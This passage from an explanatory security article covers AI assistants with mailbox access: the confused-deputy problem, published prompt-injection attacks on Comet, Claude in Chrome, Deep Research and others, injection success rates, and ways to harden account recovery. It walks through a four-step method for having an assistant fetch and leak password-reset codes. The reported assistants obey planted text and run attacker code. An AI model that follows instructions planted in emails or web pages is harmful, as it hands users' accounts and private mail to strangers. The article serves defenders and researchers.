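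In the invoice example, the mail provider has no grounds to refuse the assistant. Each request contains a message's identifier and a valid token, but no information about who wanted the message or why, so a request for the reset email looks just like one for the supplier's last email. *Ambient authority* is power that comes with a session in this way, without being specified in the request. A logged-in browser has it too, since it adds its proof of login to every request it sends to the mail website.

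This becomes more dangerous when someone other than the user can influence what the assistant asks for. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy illustrated the problem with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

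The company kept its billing records in a file in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy argued that no single line of the compiler was wrong. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. The customer chose the file, but the compiler used the company's permission to write to it. The free-software project GNU describes the general condition as a separation between designation and authorization. Hardy doesn't use the term "ambient authority", but teachers now apply it to his example, as in UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*.

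An assistant with mailbox access can be misused in the same way as the compiler. A stranger has no right to read the user's mail, but can send an email with instructions to find the latest password reset message and forward it. If the assistant follows them, it uses the user's permission to open a message the stranger chose. The mail provider allows this because the assistant's token is valid, just as the operating system allowed the compiler to write to the file because it had permission.

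The assistant is worse off than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, but a language model has no such separation between the user's request and a stranger's email. Tymshare's first repair was a command that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each file, which works only if the program can identify whose request it is carrying out. Google advises users of its Gmail server not to have an assistant process mail from unverified sources, but this is hard to follow with an inbox that accepts mail from anyone.

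Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a particular thing and give permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not have given it one for the billing records because they didn't have one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that such systems are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, in which a program names a thing and the system checks whether the program has permission to use it.

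The equivalent for mail would be to give the assistant only the conversation the user has selected. A stranger's message could still mislead the assistant about the conversation's contents, but the assistant could not open a password-reset email elsewhere in the mailbox. It also could not search ten years of mail for a half-remembered booking, and that kind of search is one of the main reasons people connect an assistant.

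## How attackers have used an assistant's mailbox access

Researchers have twice published working attacks that used an AI assistant's access to a mailbox to take over the user's accounts. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* showed how a comment on a web page could make Perplexity's Comet browser hand over an emailed login code. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome*, published in August 2026, describes takeovers of Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts through Anthropic's browser extension. Other researchers have made assistants leak mail without taking over an account.

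### The common pattern

The attack combines an ordinary password reset or emailed login with prompt injection:

1. An outsider enters the victim's email address on a service's login or "forgot password" page, and the service emails a code or link to the victim.
2. The victim asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent mail. The material it reads includes text that the outsider planted.
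3. The assistant treats the planted text as instructions and finds the service's message in the mailbox.
4. The code or link reaches the outsider, who uses it to get in.

The first two steps can happen in either order. The assistant acts as a confused deputy. The service receives a correct code, so it has no more basis for blocking the attacker than the mail provider does.

These attacks work only if the assistant can read private mail, also reads text written by strangers, and has some way to send information out. An inbox meets the first two conditions because it holds private mail and anyone can write to it. The assistants in these demonstrations didn't need to send any email to meet the third. In most cases, the stolen text left through a public comment or a request to a web address. Asking the user to approve each outgoing email, as most mail connectors do by default, would therefore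 not have stopped these attacks.

### Comet and an emailed login code

Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can act on any site where the user is logged in. In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit page and clicked a button for Comet to summarise it. One of the comments contained hidden instructions, which Comet followed without any further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and used it to start a new login, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code. Comet then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the code and the email address in a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could then use them to log in to the user's Perplexity account.

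Comet also supplied the victim's address and requested the code, steps an outsider would normally take. Because Comet did both at a moment when it could read the code, the attacker didn't need to know who the victim was or when they would open the page. A single comment could therefore work against anyone who asked Comet to summarise that page, as long as the attacker saw the reply before the code expired.

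Chaikin and Sahib took over only a Perplexity account. They warned that the same access could extend to banks and company systems, but didn't test this. A service that also required a code from the owner's phone would have stopped the attacker at the last step.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar agent into its own assistant, Leo. Brave says it examined Comet to compare the two. Brave had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, but Perplexity didn't dispute that it existed. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first repair two days later. Brave found that repair incomplete, concluded on 13 August that the flaw appeared to be fixed, and published a week later. After further testing, it added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

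PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. That could be true of the original demonstration even if close variants of it still worked. PPC Land reports that two months later Brave found a new way to plant instructions in Comet through screenshots.

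Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such attacks. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that planted web pages led the assistant to open Gmail, collect the contents of the user's emails and send them to an address the attacker controlled. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave then found another way to reach the user's mailbox from a web page.

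### Slack, X and Claude.ai through Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's assistant read and operate web pages with the user's existing logins. Zenity, an AI security company, sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail inbox. When the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, Claude followed the instructions and ran a small program written by Zenity in the browser. The user didn't have to open the email. According to Zenity, Claude could be made to run such programs whether or not it was set to ask before acting.

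The program used the browser's Gmail login to read the inbox and watch for new messages. From outside, Zenity then requested access to the victim's accounts on other services:

| Account | What Zenity requested | What arrived in the inbox | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | An ordinary login | A confirmation code | The user's message history, and the ability to post as them |
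| X | A password reset | A confirmation code | A new password and a logged-in session |
| Claude.ai | An ordinary login | A sign-in link | Past chats, uploaded files and connected services |

Once the program was running, it searched the mail by itself, so Claude had little chance to refuse. Zenity also automated the outsider's part, using a second copy of Claude in Chrome to fill in Slack's login form.

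The third takeover also gives the intruder use of any service connected to the Claude.ai account, which may include Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. If the mailbox is connected, access to either the mailbox or the assistant's account can therefore lead to the other. The assistant's account can also give an intruder access to services that the mailbox alone can't unlock. In the eleven-account example, control of the mailbox did not open the code host, which required an authenticator app. If the owner had connected the code host to the assistant, an intruder in the assistant's account could have used that connection without supplying a code.

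Starting the same way as in the Gmail attack, Zenity also shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with an outside account. That account keeps its access after the owner changes the password, so regaining the accounts would not undo all the damage.

Anthropic did not treat the findings as a vulnerability it had to fix. Zenity filed its first report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, on 27 December 2025. It filed a second, which included the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026, and HackerOne closed it as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January the first report was closed as "informative", a status for useful reports that need no immediate fix, and Anthropic said the second was ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August 2026 that the findings remained unpatched, and Zenity wrote the same.

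Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, also from August 2026, describes safeguards added or improved since the winter but doesn't mention Zenity. One set of automated checks scans what Claude reads for planted instructions, and another compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. The second check is relevant to Zenity's attack because running a stranger's program isn't part of summarising mail. It is unclear whether the check stops this attack, and Anthropic appears to have announced no specific fix.

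Zenity published a related attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, at the same time. According to SecurityWeek, a planted comment on X led Atlas to send phishing messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts and, in another test, to place an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker. Neither test needed a code from the mailbox, because the user was already logged in to the sites. OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026. SecurityWeek saw no easy fix, because the attack relies on the browser's intended ability to read one site and act on another.

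### Leaks that stopped short of a takeover

A larger group of demonstrations ended when private mail reached the researchers. One of the best documented involved Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report on them. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which Deep Research was connected to Gmail and could browse the web. The researchers planted an email in the inbox. When the user then asked for research on that day's mail, Deep Research took an employee's name and address from a different message and sent them to the researchers' server.

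The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but several earlier versions had failed. The 100 percent success rate therefore applies to one refined attack on one product, and is weak evidence of how often an average attempt would succeed. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user nor a company monitoring its employees' computers and network traffic would have seen the leak. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

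PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, from January 2026, describes a similar leak from Superhuman, an email program with its own assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant leaked the full text of several sensitive emails. The researchers also extracted parts of more than 40 emails with a single response. As in Zenity's test, the user didn't have to open the planted email for the attack to work.

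Planted text can also come from outside the mailbox. In another test, the user asked a related product, Superhuman Go, about a website of customer reviews. Instructions on that site, which a filter for suspicious mail would not have caught, caused Superhuman Go to leak financial figures from the user's Gmail.

Superhuman received the first report on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. It disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. In January, PromptArmor reported further problems, which required another round of fixes. PromptArmor ranked Superhuman's response among the best it had seen for flaws of this kind.

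PromptArmor later found a comparable leak in OpenAI's Codex, an agent best known for writing software. According to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, a request to sort through email was enough to trigger the leak, and the stolen messages included security-related notifications and legal correspondence. Those notifications come closer than anything else in these leaks to what an account thief would want. PromptArmor reported the problem on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

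In an attack that Check Point Research reported on 8 September 2026, the instructions reached ChatGPT in a different way. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), a user might paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation, or use a customised version of ChatGPT with the instructions built in. ChatGPT then answered the user's next message normally while also carrying out a hidden task. In the demonstration, it read email from the user's connected Gmail account and passed it to another person's ChatGPT account through an internal service that both sessions could reach.

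TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* notes that the possible damage grew with every app the user had connected. OpenAI confirmed it had shut down the internal service involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report.

### When leaked mail contains a live code

None of these leaks involved an account takeover, but a leaked password-reset message could lead to one if its link or code still worked. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) lists credentials among the data the Deep Research flaw could have exposed.

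The outsider's main difficulty is timing. The code has to arrive before the assistant reads the mail, and the leaked copy has to reach the outsider before the code expires. Suppose the user asks for a summary once a day, at a time the outsider can't predict. A code that lasts ten minutes has about a 1 in 144 chance of being valid when the assistant reads it, since a day has 144 ten-minute periods. A link that lasts 24 hours, the longest NIST allows for emailed recovery messages, would almost always be valid. Repeated requests would improve the odds, but the user might notice the extra messages.

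Both takeover demonstrations avoided this problem. Comet requested the code itself, and Zenity's program waited for each message to arrive. The channel Check Point found carried commands to ChatGPT and results back, so an outsider could in principle have requested a code and then sent a command to fetch it, though Check Point demonstrated only the theft of mail. Setting an assistant to start work whenever a new message arrives, as ChatGPT allows, also shortens the wait.

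Even without a live code, leaked mail may contain old passwords like those used against Twitter in 2009.

### Researchers' tests and real victims

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as tests. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a real victim losing an account through an assistant's mailbox access. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, describes ShadowLeak as a flaw that could have led to harm but did not.

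Most of the researchers also had a commercial interest. Zenity, Radware, PromptArmor and Check Point sell security products or services, and Radware's report ends with an invitation to try its protection for AI agents. This gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples and leave out products that resisted the attacks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Perplexity, OpenAI and Superhuman all changed their products after receiving reports, which they probably would not have done if the flaws were not real. Zenity's account has less outside support, because Anthropic's classification of the report does not show whether the individual takeovers happened.

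The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. In several of the tests, the user received the summary or answer they asked for and saw no sign of the theft. A victim who later lost an account would probably suspect a stolen password, and the service's records would show a login with a correct code. Anthropic says the library of attacks it uses to train Claude draws partly on "real-world monitoring". This suggests that people outside research teams are attempting prompt injection, although Anthropic doesn't say how often or whether any of them wanted login codes.

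### How often planted instructions succeed now

AI companies now publish the share of test attacks that succeed against their models, and the newest models do much better than those of a year ago. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the safety report published with a new model. Anthropic gave newer results when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying users, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarises the system card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model OpenAI released in September.

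| Model | Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, attacks from professional testers | No added safeguards | 3.8% |
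| Claude Opus 5 | Same | With safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | With safeguards | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. OpenAI reports its result as resistance to attacks, which rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Those attacks came from the same automated approach OpenAI uses in training, so the model may be less resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

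The Decoder notes that Claude's zero percent attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios holds only with Auto Mode on, which is software around the model that scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. Such protections have improved a great deal since November 2025. On the same browser test, 17.6 percent of the attacks that reached the older Opus 4.5 succeeded without added safeguards, and 16.7 percent succeeded with the strongest ones available that month. Zenity filed its first report in December 2025, when the safeguards did little against attacks of this strength.

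A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At OpenAI's rate of 0.21 percent per attempt, a hundred attempts would give an attacker a 19 percent chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower if the attacker keeps repeating the same attempts, because in some situations all of them fail. At 17.8 percent per attempt, for example, the formula makes success within 200 attempts almost certain, yet every attempt against Opus 4.6 failed in about a fifth of cases. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

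An attacker can also try many people once each. At a success rate of 0.21 percent, planted text that reached 10,000 users' assistants would succeed about 21 times. Not all of those successes would yield an account, since none of the published rates measures the theft of login codes, and Anthropic says the attacks that got past Fable 5's safeguards succeeded only in low-severity scenarios. In its help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic still tells users that the risk is "not zero" and that a successful attack could expose their data. OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved", eSecurity Planet reports, and compares it to scams, which also keep changing as people learn to recognise the old ones.

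## Changing how important accounts are recovered

A stronger mailbox login keeps strangers out, but it doesn't affect an assistant that already has permission to read the mail. The owner can limit what that assistant, or an outsider steering it, could take over only by changing the other accounts so that fewer of them can be recovered through the mailbox.

### Where an account holder should start

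The owner should start with the mailbox because most other accounts depend on it. They should turn on two-factor authentication and set up at least two ways to log in, so that losing one doesn't force them into account recovery. A pair of security keys, small devices that hold a login key and plug into a computer or tap against a phone, is a good choice. Google's *New research* (2019) describes a year-long study in which no user who logged in only with security keys fell for targeted phishing.

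Google also found that texting a code to a recovery phone number stopped 76 percent of targeted attacks. Google was using the number to challenge suspicious logins, so an intruder who had the password needed the phone as well. The rule that another recovery method can't make an account safer still applies to a number that can reset the password by itself, because it gives an intruder another way in.

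The owner should next replace any old recovery address, adding and testing the new one before deleting the old one. *SoK: Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* (2024) points out that people often register a university or work address as the backup for their personal mailbox and later leave the institution. Checking the settings page is safer than relying on memory, since 34 percent of users in a Google experiment couldn't recall their secondary email address.

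After that come the accounts that open others:

- **The domain registrar.** In the eleven-account example, protecting this one account put three out of the intruder's reach.
- **Cloud storage.** It may contain backup codes, scanned identity documents or a file of passwords.
- **The password manager.** Many encrypt their contents so that the company can't read them, and an emailed link may then restore the subscription but not the passwords. The owner has to keep the means of recovery, as the 2025 version of *SoK* stresses.
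- **The Apple or Google account that syncs passkeys.** Anyone who takes it over may gain the passkeys too.

Money and work accounts come next. Banks often require more than an email already, so payment services and payroll may need more attention. Employers usually set the recovery rules for work accounts, and they can use proofs of identity that a public website can't. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, surveyed large organisations for *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026). Among those confident that they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey, 40 percent attributed their confidence to checks by a manager or colleague.

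After each change, the owner should try a password reset in a private browser window. The test has to include setting a new password and logging in, because some sites ask for the second factor only at that point.

### What each option does to the emailed reset

Most security options add a way to log in. They don't protect an account from someone who can read its owner's mail if the service still accepts email alone for account recovery.

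| Option | Effect on the email route | How the owner could get locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Usually adds a second door and leaves the emailed reset open | Losing the device, or the account that syncs the passkey |
| Authenticator app | Blocks email alone if the service requires the app's code and won't accept an emailed one instead | Losing the phone without a backup |
| Security key | Blocks email alone under the same conditions | Losing every registered key |
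| Printed recovery codes | Usually add a door for someone who has lost the second factor; at a few services they replace email | Losing the paper |
| Recovery-only mailbox | Moves the email route to an inbox the assistant can't read | Losing access to that mailbox |
| Trusted contact | Usually adds a second door | Being unable to reach the contact |

Tuta, an encrypted mail provider, uses recovery codes instead of email for account recovery. A user without two-factor authentication needs the password or the recovery code, and a user with it needs any two of the password, the second factor and the code. Büttner and Gruschka found a similar option at Apple in January 2023. An owner who set up a printable recovery key could recover the account only with that key. However, *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues, 2024)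 cites reports of thieves setting or changing the key on stolen iPhones to get into the owner's Apple account.

Where the owner keeps a recovery code matters as much as having one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 281 Tuta users, of whom 229 knew what their recovery code was for. About a third of these kept it in a password manager, 14 percent had written it down and 11 percent had printed it. Only 15 percent mentioned a second copy or method. Wang and colleagues warn that when backup codes are kept with the passwords, one break-in can expose both.

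A recovery-only mailbox is particularly useful to someone who wants an assistant to read their everyday mail. The owner registers important accounts to a second address and doesn't connect the assistant to it. The second address has to replace the first if the service would otherwise still send resets there. The new mailbox needs its own second factor and must not use the everyday mailbox for recovery or forward messages to it. The owner also has to log in now and then. Tuta disabled free accounts after six months without use, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found 23 discussion threads started by people who had lost accounts that way.

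A trusted contact receives a recovery code and passes it to the account owner. The contact should do this in person or by phone, because a code forwarded by email ends up in the inbox that the assistant reads. Owners should also write down whom they chose. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier test of this method in which users often forgot whom they had chosen.

### Why a passkey may not protect the account

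Suppose a website accepts either a passkey (*K*) or a password (*P*), and resets the password by email (*E*). In the notation used earlier:

*X* ⇐ *K* ∨ *P*

*P* ⇐ *E*

Replacing *P* with *E* gives:

*X* ⇐ *K* ∨ *E*

Someone who can read the inbox can still open the account without the passkey. The passkey does protect an owner who uses it from typing a password into a fake site. But while the account still has a password, a fake site can hide the passkey option or falsely report that it failed, then ask for the password. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) rates this attack as easy to set up.

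In 2024, 15 of the large websites that Wang and colleagues tested accepted a passkey as the only proof at login, but accounts on all 15 could also be opened through email alone. None of the websites they tested relied only on passkeys.

Turning on two-factor authentication made much more difference. If the password now works only with a text code (*S*), the rule becomes:

*X* ⇐ *K* ∨ (*P* ∧ *S*)

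If the password can be reset by email, this reduces to *K* ∨ (*E* ∧ *S*), so the intruder needs the text messages as well as the inbox. Of the 14 sites that supported passkeys with two-factor authentication on, only one could still be opened with email alone. An owner who has created a passkey should therefore also turn on two-factor authentication, or delete the password if the service allows it and doesn't email sign-in links.

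### What a service should change

A service can prevent account takeover through email alone, for all its users, by requiring a second proof of identity during a password reset. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 33 sites with two-factor authentication did so. At another 12, an attacker needed only one channel to take over an account, because the site accepted the same email, text or app code for both the reset and the second factor.

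Asking for two proofs at the reset prevents this even when email is one of them:

*P* ⇐ *E* ∧ *S*

*X* ⇐ *P* ∧ *E*

These combine to *X* ⇐ *E* ∧ *S*. The service still uses email in both places, but email is no longer enough.

In their 2025 Black Hat talk, Rao and Sonkeri argued that logins have moved from passwords to fingerprints and passkeys while recovery still depends on email and text messages. They recommend that services:

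- always require two proofs for recovery, and check both before changing anything;
- let users choose those proofs from the same set they use to log in;
- require a new password, and end all other sessions once recovery succeeds;
- verify every recovery address before relying on it.

The second recommendation is safe if the service always requires two different items from the set, because no single channel can then supply both. Without that rule, Wang and colleagues' findings about reused channels suggest it would be risky. The last recommendation guards against typing errors, since a mistyped recovery address may belong to a stranger, who would then receive the reset messages.

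Services can also delay the most damaging changes, such as replacing the recovery address, removing the second factor or transferring a domain. A delay helps only if a warning reaches the owner in time, so Wang and colleagues advise against sending warnings through a channel also used for authentication. Rao and Sonkeri propose alerting users through the recovery channel and any open session when someone requests a recovery, and through every channel when it succeeds. An alert shown in a session already open on the owner's phone doesn't depend on the mailbox.

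### The US government's rules

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turn much of this into requirements for US government services. The part on managing logins, SP 800-63B-4, recognises four general ways to recover an account:

- **A saved recovery code**, which the user prints or writes down. It must contain at least 64 random bits, and the service replaces it after one use.
- **An issued recovery code**, which the service sends to an address on file. It must have at least six digits. One sent by post within the contiguous United States can last up to 21 days, far longer than an emailed or texted one.
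- **A recovery contact**, a trusted person who receives the code. The service may allow an extra 24 hours for that person to pass it on.
- **A repeat of the original identity check.**

The rules for recovering an account depend on how well its login protects it. If the account has only single-factor login, a single code sent by email is enough to comply.

Under NIST's guidelines, a user recovering an account with two-factor login has to combine an emailed code with something else. If that is a second recovery code, the two must be "obtained using different methods", which NIST lists as saved codes, issued codes and recovery contacts. An emailed code and a texted code are both issued codes, so on a plain reading they don't qualify together. This rule is stricter than most of the two-proof resets that Wang and colleagues found, which commonly combined email with a text message.

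NIST bans emailing login codes and codes that link a new login device to an account. It still allows emailed recovery codes, even though a user who completes recovery can then add new login devices. The second proof required for two-factor accounts makes up for this weakness, but single-factor accounts have no equivalent protection.

NIST also requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to tell the recipient how to object if they didn't make the change. These rules would stop most intruders who control only an inbox, unless the inbox also contains the second proof, such as a photo of a saved code that the owner emailed to themselves.

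### Recovery that depends on the risk

Some services compare details of a recovery request, such as the browser and network address, with the user's past logins. They follow the ordinary procedure if the details look familiar, ask for more proof if they look unusual, and may refuse the request if it looks like an attack.

Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, began by testing account recovery at Google, between October 2021 and March 2022. They used four accounts and varied whether Google recognized the browser and the network. For an account with a recovery email and no second factor, a request from a familiar browser and network needed only email verification. When the browser was unfamiliar, Google first asked for an old password, but the researchers could skip the question and carry on.

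Two-factor authentication changed the procedure more. In one test, the account used codes sent by text message, and the researchers acted as if they had lost access to its mailbox. From a familiar browser, they could confirm the phone, register a new email address and receive a reset message there after 48 hours. Google notified the account holder during the wait so that a real owner could stop the process. From an unfamiliar browser, the researchers needed both the phone and the original mailbox.

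The researchers then tested LinkedIn, Amazon, Dropbox and GOG, a games shop. They logged in to new accounts more than 20 times over about six weeks to establish a pattern, and also used some older accounts. In January 2023 they tried to recover the accounts from the usual browser and from Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. LinkedIn added a puzzle for Tor users, who had to solve it up to five times. Amazon sometimes added one. Dropbox and GOG handled both attempts the same way.

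Büttner and colleagues rank the extra checks by how much they add once an attacker already controls the recovery email:

| Level | Extra check | Found at | Value against someone reading the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Dropbox, GOG | None |
| 1 | A puzzle | LinkedIn, Amazon | Very little, since a person can solve it |
| 2 | Background knowledge, such as an old password | Google | Some, unless the answer is in old mail |
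| 3 | A second factor the user set up earlier | Google | High, if it doesn't also arrive by email |

The last column applies their ranking to a mailbox reader. The checks are also less likely to appear when an assistant makes the request from its user's own browser. Risk-based recovery is therefore better at stopping an outsider on another computer than at stopping an assistant that follows an outsider's instructions.

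These tests were small and are several years old. Google's recovery procedure sometimes changed from one day to the next with the same account and settings, so owners can't count on getting the stricter version.

### The case for keeping email

Email recovery keeps people from being locked out of their accounts, a problem much more common than a targeted attack. People forget passwords and lose phones all the time, and someone who has lost their other means of access can often still reach their email from a borrowed computer. Google estimated in 2019 that only about one user in a million faced the kind of attacker who breaks into accounts for hire. Making recovery stricter for everyone could lock out far more owners than it protected from such attackers.

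The figures on access problems support this argument, although they measure different things:

- In a Google experiment, 38 percent of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to prove who they were.
- In *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of the two-factor system Duo, most of the survey respondents who explained a failed login said they didn't have their phone.
- Of the 29 people in the Tuta survey who had tried to recover an account, 20 succeeded and seven lost it.
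- In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 11,000 adults, 47 percent said they were likely to abandon a purchase or login if they forgot the password.

The first two figures include people who could have gone home and fetched the phone. The Tuta survey comes closer to measuring permanent loss, but it went out in a newsletter that people who had lost their accounts may not have received. Some of the seven losses also had other causes, including hacking. Rao and Sonkeri state in their slides that four out of five users had forgotten a credential within 90 days, but they don't name a source.

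Each extra requirement also keeps out some owners. Google (2015) reported that 79 percent of users could recall the city they had given as their birthplace, and 74 percent their father's middle name. An attacker with ten guesses at each question would get the first right 6.9 percent of the time and the second 14.6 percent. If success on one question were independent of success on the other, requiring both would let in about 1 percent of attackers and only about 58 percent of owners. The second question would stop most of the attackers who had passed the first, but it would also turn away about a quarter of the owners who had.

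Stricter rules are hardest on people with one phone, no spare device and nowhere safe to keep a printed code. They also make recovery harder for someone who loses a phone while travelling, because risk-based systems treat a new device on an unfamiliar network as suspicious. Passkeys don't remove the problem. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) says they eliminate the need for credential recovery, but also notes that a user with a passkey on only one device loses it with the device. Syncing reduces that risk, as *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) explains, but the owner then depends on the account used for syncing.

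Strict recovery can weaken security by putting people off two-factor authentication. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, report that fear of losing the second factor is one of the main reasons people resist this method. The fear is reasonable, because people can be locked out of their accounts. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, gives the example of a Reddit user who has lost the password, the second factor and the backup codes, and has no other way back in.

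This is a strong case for using email as one part of account recovery, and for using it alone on accounts that matter little. The case is weaker for accounts that give access to many others. The one-in-a-million estimate covers hired attackers who targeted specific people in 2019, but not an attacker who plants one instruction where thousands of assistants will read it.

### Which accounts justify the trouble

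The choice depends on how much the change reduces the chance of a takeover, how much it increases the chance of a lockout, and how bad each would be. Let *a* be the reduction in the yearly chance of a takeover and *b* the increase in the yearly chance of a lockout. If *T* and *L* are the costs of each, stricter recovery is worthwhile when:

*a* × *T* > *b* × *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the email route cuts the chance of a takeover from 0.5 to 0.1 percent a year and raises the chance of a lockout from 0.1 to 1 percent. The change makes sense only if a takeover would be more than 2.25 times as harmful as a lockout. Nobody appears to have measured the real chances for individual accounts. If connecting an assistant makes a takeover through the inbox more likely, removing the email route prevents more takeovers, while the risk of a lockout stays the same.

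Changing the recovery method is usually worth the trouble for the main mailbox, the registrar and the password manager, because losing one of them also means losing every account it opens. It is also usually worthwhile for payroll and payment accounts, where an intruder can move money quickly and the company can usually restore access after checking the owner's identity. It is rarely worthwhile for a forum account or a shop account with no stored card, because the owner can open a new one after a lockout and an intruder gains little.

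Photo storage is harder to judge because an intruder might delete the pictures, but an owner who loses the only recovery code might permanently lose access to them. A separate copy reduces the harm in either case, and the owner should make one before making the account harder to recover.

Someone who can't risk a lockout can keep email recovery but send the recovery messages to a separate mailbox that no assistant reads. If they lose their phone, they can still recover the account from a borrowed computer, provided they can log in to that mailbox without the phone. A printed backup code for the mailbox, kept away from the phone, would make that possible.

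## Limiting what an assistant can see and do in a mailbox

An owner can get help with their mail without giving an assistant the whole mailbox. The table lists six arrangements, ordered from least to most by how much power they give the assistant to reset passwords on the owner's other accounts.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What work it rules out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate address that receives chosen mail | Seeing the main inbox or its archive | Searching old mail, or handling anything the owner didn't foresee | A forwarding rule lets reset messages through |
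| Selected folders | Reading mail anywhere else | Finding or sorting messages outside those folders | A reset message lands in an allowed folder |
| Headers only | Reading links and codes in the body | Summaries and informed replies | A service puts the code in the subject line |
| Full reading, drafts but no sending | Writing to others as the owner | Replying while the owner is away | The code leaves through the web or a shared document |
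| Full reading and sending | Filling in a reset page, if the assistant has no browser | Bookings and other work on websites | The owner approves a harmful message out of habit |
| Browser logged in to mail | Only what the mail site's own password prompts block | Very little | The assistant requests, reads and completes a reset |

The biggest increase comes between headers only and full reading, and permission to send adds much less.

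### Forwarded mail and selected folders

Forwarding is safer than filtering because the owner chooses what gets through. With forwarding, a message that matches no rule stays in the main inbox, whereas a filter that blocks reset messages lets through any it doesn't recognise.

The usual mistake is to forward mail based only on its sender. In the eleven-account example, suppose the owner forwards everything from the domain registrar to the assistant so it can track renewals. This would include the registrar's reset messages, which someone steering the assistant could use to take over the registrar account, the work mailbox and payroll. Forwarding only messages that also have "renewal" in the subject would avoid most of this risk.

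An assistant with its own email address can also use it to open accounts, and can then reset their passwords. *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a user who had xAI's Grok Bot register for three AI services from its own mailbox. Perplexity accepted the registration. Claude's email contained only a login button, and the bot couldn't get the link behind it. The bot also opened a ChatGPT account, but it was disabled within half an hour. With this arrangement, the bot can't get into the owner's existing accounts unless one of them sends recovery messages to the bot's address.

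Strangers can also write to the new address. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes a service that gives AI agents their own inboxes and scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. An owner could instead accept only mail forwarded from their main address, though a forwarded message may still contain a stranger's instructions.

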